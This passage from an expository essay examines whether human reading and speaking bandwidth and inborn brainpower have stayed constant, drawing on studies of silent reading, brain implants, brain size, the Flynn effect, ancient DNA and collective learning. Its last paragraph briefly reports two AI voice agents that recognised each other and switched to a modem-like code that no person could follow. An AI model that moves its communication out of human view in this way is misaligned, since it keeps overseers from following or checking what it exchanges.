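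A bigger change may have come long before that. Greek scribes wrote without spaces between words, and Latin scribes did the same from about the second century CE. In 1927 the Hungarian scholar Josef Balogh argued that ancient readers normally had to read aloud. His most famous evidence was a passage in which Augustine seems to find it remarkable that Bishop Ambrose of Milan read silently in the 380s. Paul Saenger, a historian of books, argued in 1997 that silent reading became common only after Irish scribes began to separate words in the seventh century and the practice spread across Europe.

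Many classicists disagree. Bernard Knox pointed out in 1968 that in a play by Euripides, first performed in 428 BCE, Theseus silently reads his dead wife's letter and only then cries out at what it says. The audience must have found this normal, or the scene would not have worked. Myles Burnyeat added the astronomer Ptolemy's remark that people tend to keep quiet when they study a text closely. Augustine may have been surprised only that Ambrose read silently in front of visitors.

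Early Latin scribes put dots between words, but later Romans gave up the practice, so they can't have found unspaced text unbearable. In experiments, removing the spaces from English slows readers by about 30–50%, but those readers had practiced with spaces all their lives. Thai and Chinese readers manage without spaces, and adding them to Chinese text made little difference in a 2008 study by Xuejun Bai and colleagues.

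One can still put a rough upper limit on the gain. If every ancient reader read aloud, switching to silent reading would have raised their speed by about 30%. If unspaced text also halved their speed, both changes together would have made reading about 2.6 times as fast. The true figure is probably much smaller, since at least some people in antiquity read silently and all of them had practice with unspaced text. Bandwidth would still have increased, but the change came gradually, and centuries before growth took off.

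### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain interfaces might raise human bandwidth by bypassing the mouth and hands. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through such an interface in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts expected the technology to match speech by 2020, a forecast Nordmann mocked in 2008.

The forecast was too optimistic, though less absurd than it looked. By 2021 a paralysed man could write 90 letters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting. In 2023 one implant decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, and another group's reached 78 with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. The table converts some of these rates into bits, using Zheng and Meister's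 assumptions for typing (five letters per word and 1 bit per letter).

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 238 | 20 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 15 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant, 2023 (record) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Speech implant, home use, 2025 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |

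Implants for moving a cursor are at a similar stage. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second clicking squares on a grid, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse.

Devices outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that one such device reached 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second in a 2026 test, compared with about 5 or 6 for a mouse. Another type flashes characters on a screen and detects the brain's response when the one the user wants lights up. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that a choice from 36 characters carries 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds. This limits the speed to about 3.4 bits per second, however good the software becomes.

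These interfaces are valuable to people who can't speak or move, but none lets anyone communicate faster than a healthy person talks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why adding electrodes may not change this. An implant can pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, or happened to read. The word counts as communication only if the user chose to send it, and people may make such choices slowly. Jiang accepts that nobody has measured whether a faster stream of thought exists. If it does, future implants could exceed the speed of speech. Zheng and Meister predict that they won't, and that a telephone would do just as well.

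### Have brains changed?

Human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago. Skulls of that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, among the earliest assigned to *Homo sapiens*, held brains within the modern size range, though their shape was different. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found that the braincase gradually became rounder and reached its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody can tell from a skull how this affected reasoning, but the change ended long before farming began.

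In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues reported a more recent change. They analysed 985 skulls and concluded that human brains had begun to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on knowledge held by others or written down. They compared this with ants, since some ant species with a more elaborate division of labour have smaller brains.

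Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last hundred years. Only about two dozen covered the crucial period after 3,000 years ago, and these came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. With so few skulls, a difference between regions can look like a change over time. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had certainly shrunk, but they treated the date as an open question. They may be right about the longer period, since earlier studies had found that European skulls became about 10% smaller over the last ten thousand years. Bodies also became smaller after the Ice Age, which could account for part of this.

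Even a real 10% decline in brain size would be weak evidence of a decline in intelligence. Among people today, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores is only about 0.2. A brain 10% smaller than average is roughly one standard deviation below the mean, which predicts a score about 3 IQ points lower. Even that difference is doubtful when comparing groups, since women's brains are on average about 10% smaller than men's, yet women do equally well on intelligence tests overall.

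### The rise in test scores

Scores on intelligence tests have changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Average scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013, and found that scores had risen by about 2.8 points a decade, or 28 points in a century. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles, at about 4 points a decade, compared with about 2 on vocabulary and general knowledge.

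Flynn cautioned against taking these figures at face value. If the average person today scores 100, the average person a century ago would have scored about 72 on the same scale, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Yet people at that time ran farms, railways and governments. Flynn thought schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases. A person in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

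Some of the improvement is probably still real. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated from studies of more than 600,000 people that each extra year of education raises scores by 1 to 5 points. Health matters too. American companies began to add iodine to salt in 1924, and James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated in 2017 that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. That effect seems very large for one nutrient, but severe iodine deficiency does damage the developing brain.

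Scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. Norwegian men's scores rose until the generation born around 1975 and then declined. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers within families. Genetic differences between larger and smaller families therefore can't explain the trend, so the causes must lie in how the brothers grew up.

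The rise was also much too fast to be genetic. People now make fuller use of the same inborn brainpower, at least for the kinds of reasoning that tests measure. Learning can also change the brain physically. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that learning to read, even in adulthood, alters early visual processing and creates an area that responds to written words. Reading therefore made a literate Victorian's brain different from an illiterate medieval farmer's, though both were born with much the same brain.

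### What ancient DNA can show

Humans have continued to evolve during recorded history. Ancient DNA shows that the ability to digest milk as an adult became common in Europe within roughly the last five thousand years. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared modern genomes with those of more than 8,000 people who had lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They found signs of selection at 347 places in the genome. Variants now associated with higher intelligence scores, more schooling and higher household income had also become more common.

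This is the best evidence that inborn brainpower has changed since the Ice Age, but it is indirect. Researchers identify these variants in modern societies with schools and salaries, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear what trait was useful in the past. A variant that helps someone stay in school today might have spread because it improved health or delayed childbirth. All the known variants together predict only about an eighth of the differences in schooling among people of European descent, and less in other populations.

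Migration is another problem, because one people can replace another without selection. Akbari and colleagues tried to correct for this, but a similar claim has failed before. Several studies had found that natural selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with a more uniform sample of British people, and most of the evidence disappeared.

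How fast selection could have raised ability matters more here than whether it did. If it raised the average by 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, in ten thousand years, that would be fast for evolution but would add only 0.3 points between 1700 and 1900. A 2017 study of Icelanders by Augustine Kong and colleagues found a slow trend in the other direction, because people with more of the genetic variants linked to schooling had fewer children. They estimated the loss at between 0.04 and 0.3 points a decade, far less than the gains Flynn documented.

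### More minds and better connections

Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. So nobody can know more than a small part of what humanity knows, and the total can keep growing only if people divide that knowledge among themselves.

The number of people who can read and do research has grown enormously. World population has risen about fourteenfold since 1700. In 1820 perhaps one adult in eight could read, and now about seven in eight can, so the number of literate adults has probably increased sixty- or seventyfold since then. In 1800 at most a few thousand people did scientific research, usually in their spare time. By 2018 the world had the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers, according to UNESCO.

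The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the connections between people matter as much as the number of people. He describes a society as a "collective brain", in which most inventions come from people combining and slightly improving what they have learned from others. On this view, a large and well-connected group of ordinary people will invent more than a small group of geniuses.

Henrich and his colleagues cite the Inuit of northwestern Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who took their skills with them. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The survivors' brains had not changed, and they badly needed the tools, but they had nobody to copy.

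Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on ten societies in Oceania. They counted the kinds of tools each society used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. The table shows six of the ten societies.

| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 |
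| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and more than five times as many kinds of tool, which works out to about a quarter more kinds for each doubling of population. Yap had many more kinds of tool than Santa Cruz, which had nearly as many people but less contact with others. The Trobriand Islands are an exception, since they had high contact and more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tool. With only ten societies, a few such cases make a large difference, and the evidence for contact is much weaker than the evidence for population.

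Critics doubt that the pattern extends beyond islands. Mark Collard and colleagues have compared hunter-gatherer societies and generally found that the risk of going hungry predicts their toolkits better than population does. People in the Arctic need elaborate equipment because failure is deadly. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and two colleagues argued that population size doesn't explain changes in ancient technology. Henrich and others replied that mainland foragers learn from neighbouring groups, so a census of one group is a poor measure of how many people its members can copy. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows that number.

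Experiments avoid this problem, though only on a small scale. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 366 men to design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups improved their designs more often and were less likely to lose the harder skill of making nets. In a 2014 experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, people learned to reproduce an image on a computer and passed on their methods through ten "generations". By the last generation, even the worst performers among those who could copy five people did better than the best among those who could copy only one.

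More connections between people do not always help. In a 2019 experiment, Nicolas Fay and colleagues found that people who could study more of their predecessors' paper aeroplanes made worse ones, apparently because they had too much to take in. Derex and Boyd reported in 2016 that groups whose members could all see each other's work settled on the same solution too early, while partly separated groups explored different paths and later combined the results. These findings are consistent with each person having little bandwidth. Someone who can attend to only one speaker at a time gains a lot from having more teachers to choose from, until choosing among them becomes the main difficulty.

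### What stayed constant

The claim of constancy is strongest for the inborn brainpower of individuals. It may have drifted over ten thousand years, but there is no good evidence of a change large or fast enough to matter between antiquity and the twentieth century. Bandwidth per person has probably stayed the same for speech and may have risen to as much as about double for reading. Educated adults can clearly do more with the same inborn brain than they could in antiquity.

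The rate at which people take in words from each other has stayed constant, but technology lets each speaker reach far more people. An hour's lecture delivers the same number of words to each listener whether thirty people hear it in a hall or three million hear it online, and the online audience can include people who live far away or are not yet born. Technology also helps people choose what to read. At 238 words a minute, a book of 100,000 words takes seven hours to read. A reader who needs one fact from it can find the page in a minute with an index, which saves far more time than any plausible gain in reading speed.

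Humanity's collective bandwidth and brainpower have grown. The number of trained minds has increased many times over, and each can learn from far more of the others. Individual limits therefore don't have to limit a society in the same way, unless a problem can't be divided and one person has to hold all of it in mind.

It also applies to any two people talking, whatever equipment connects them. Xie and Alanwar describe an early 2025 demonstration in which two AI voice agents began talking in English, identified each other as AI, and switched to a code of modem-like sounds that no person could follow.
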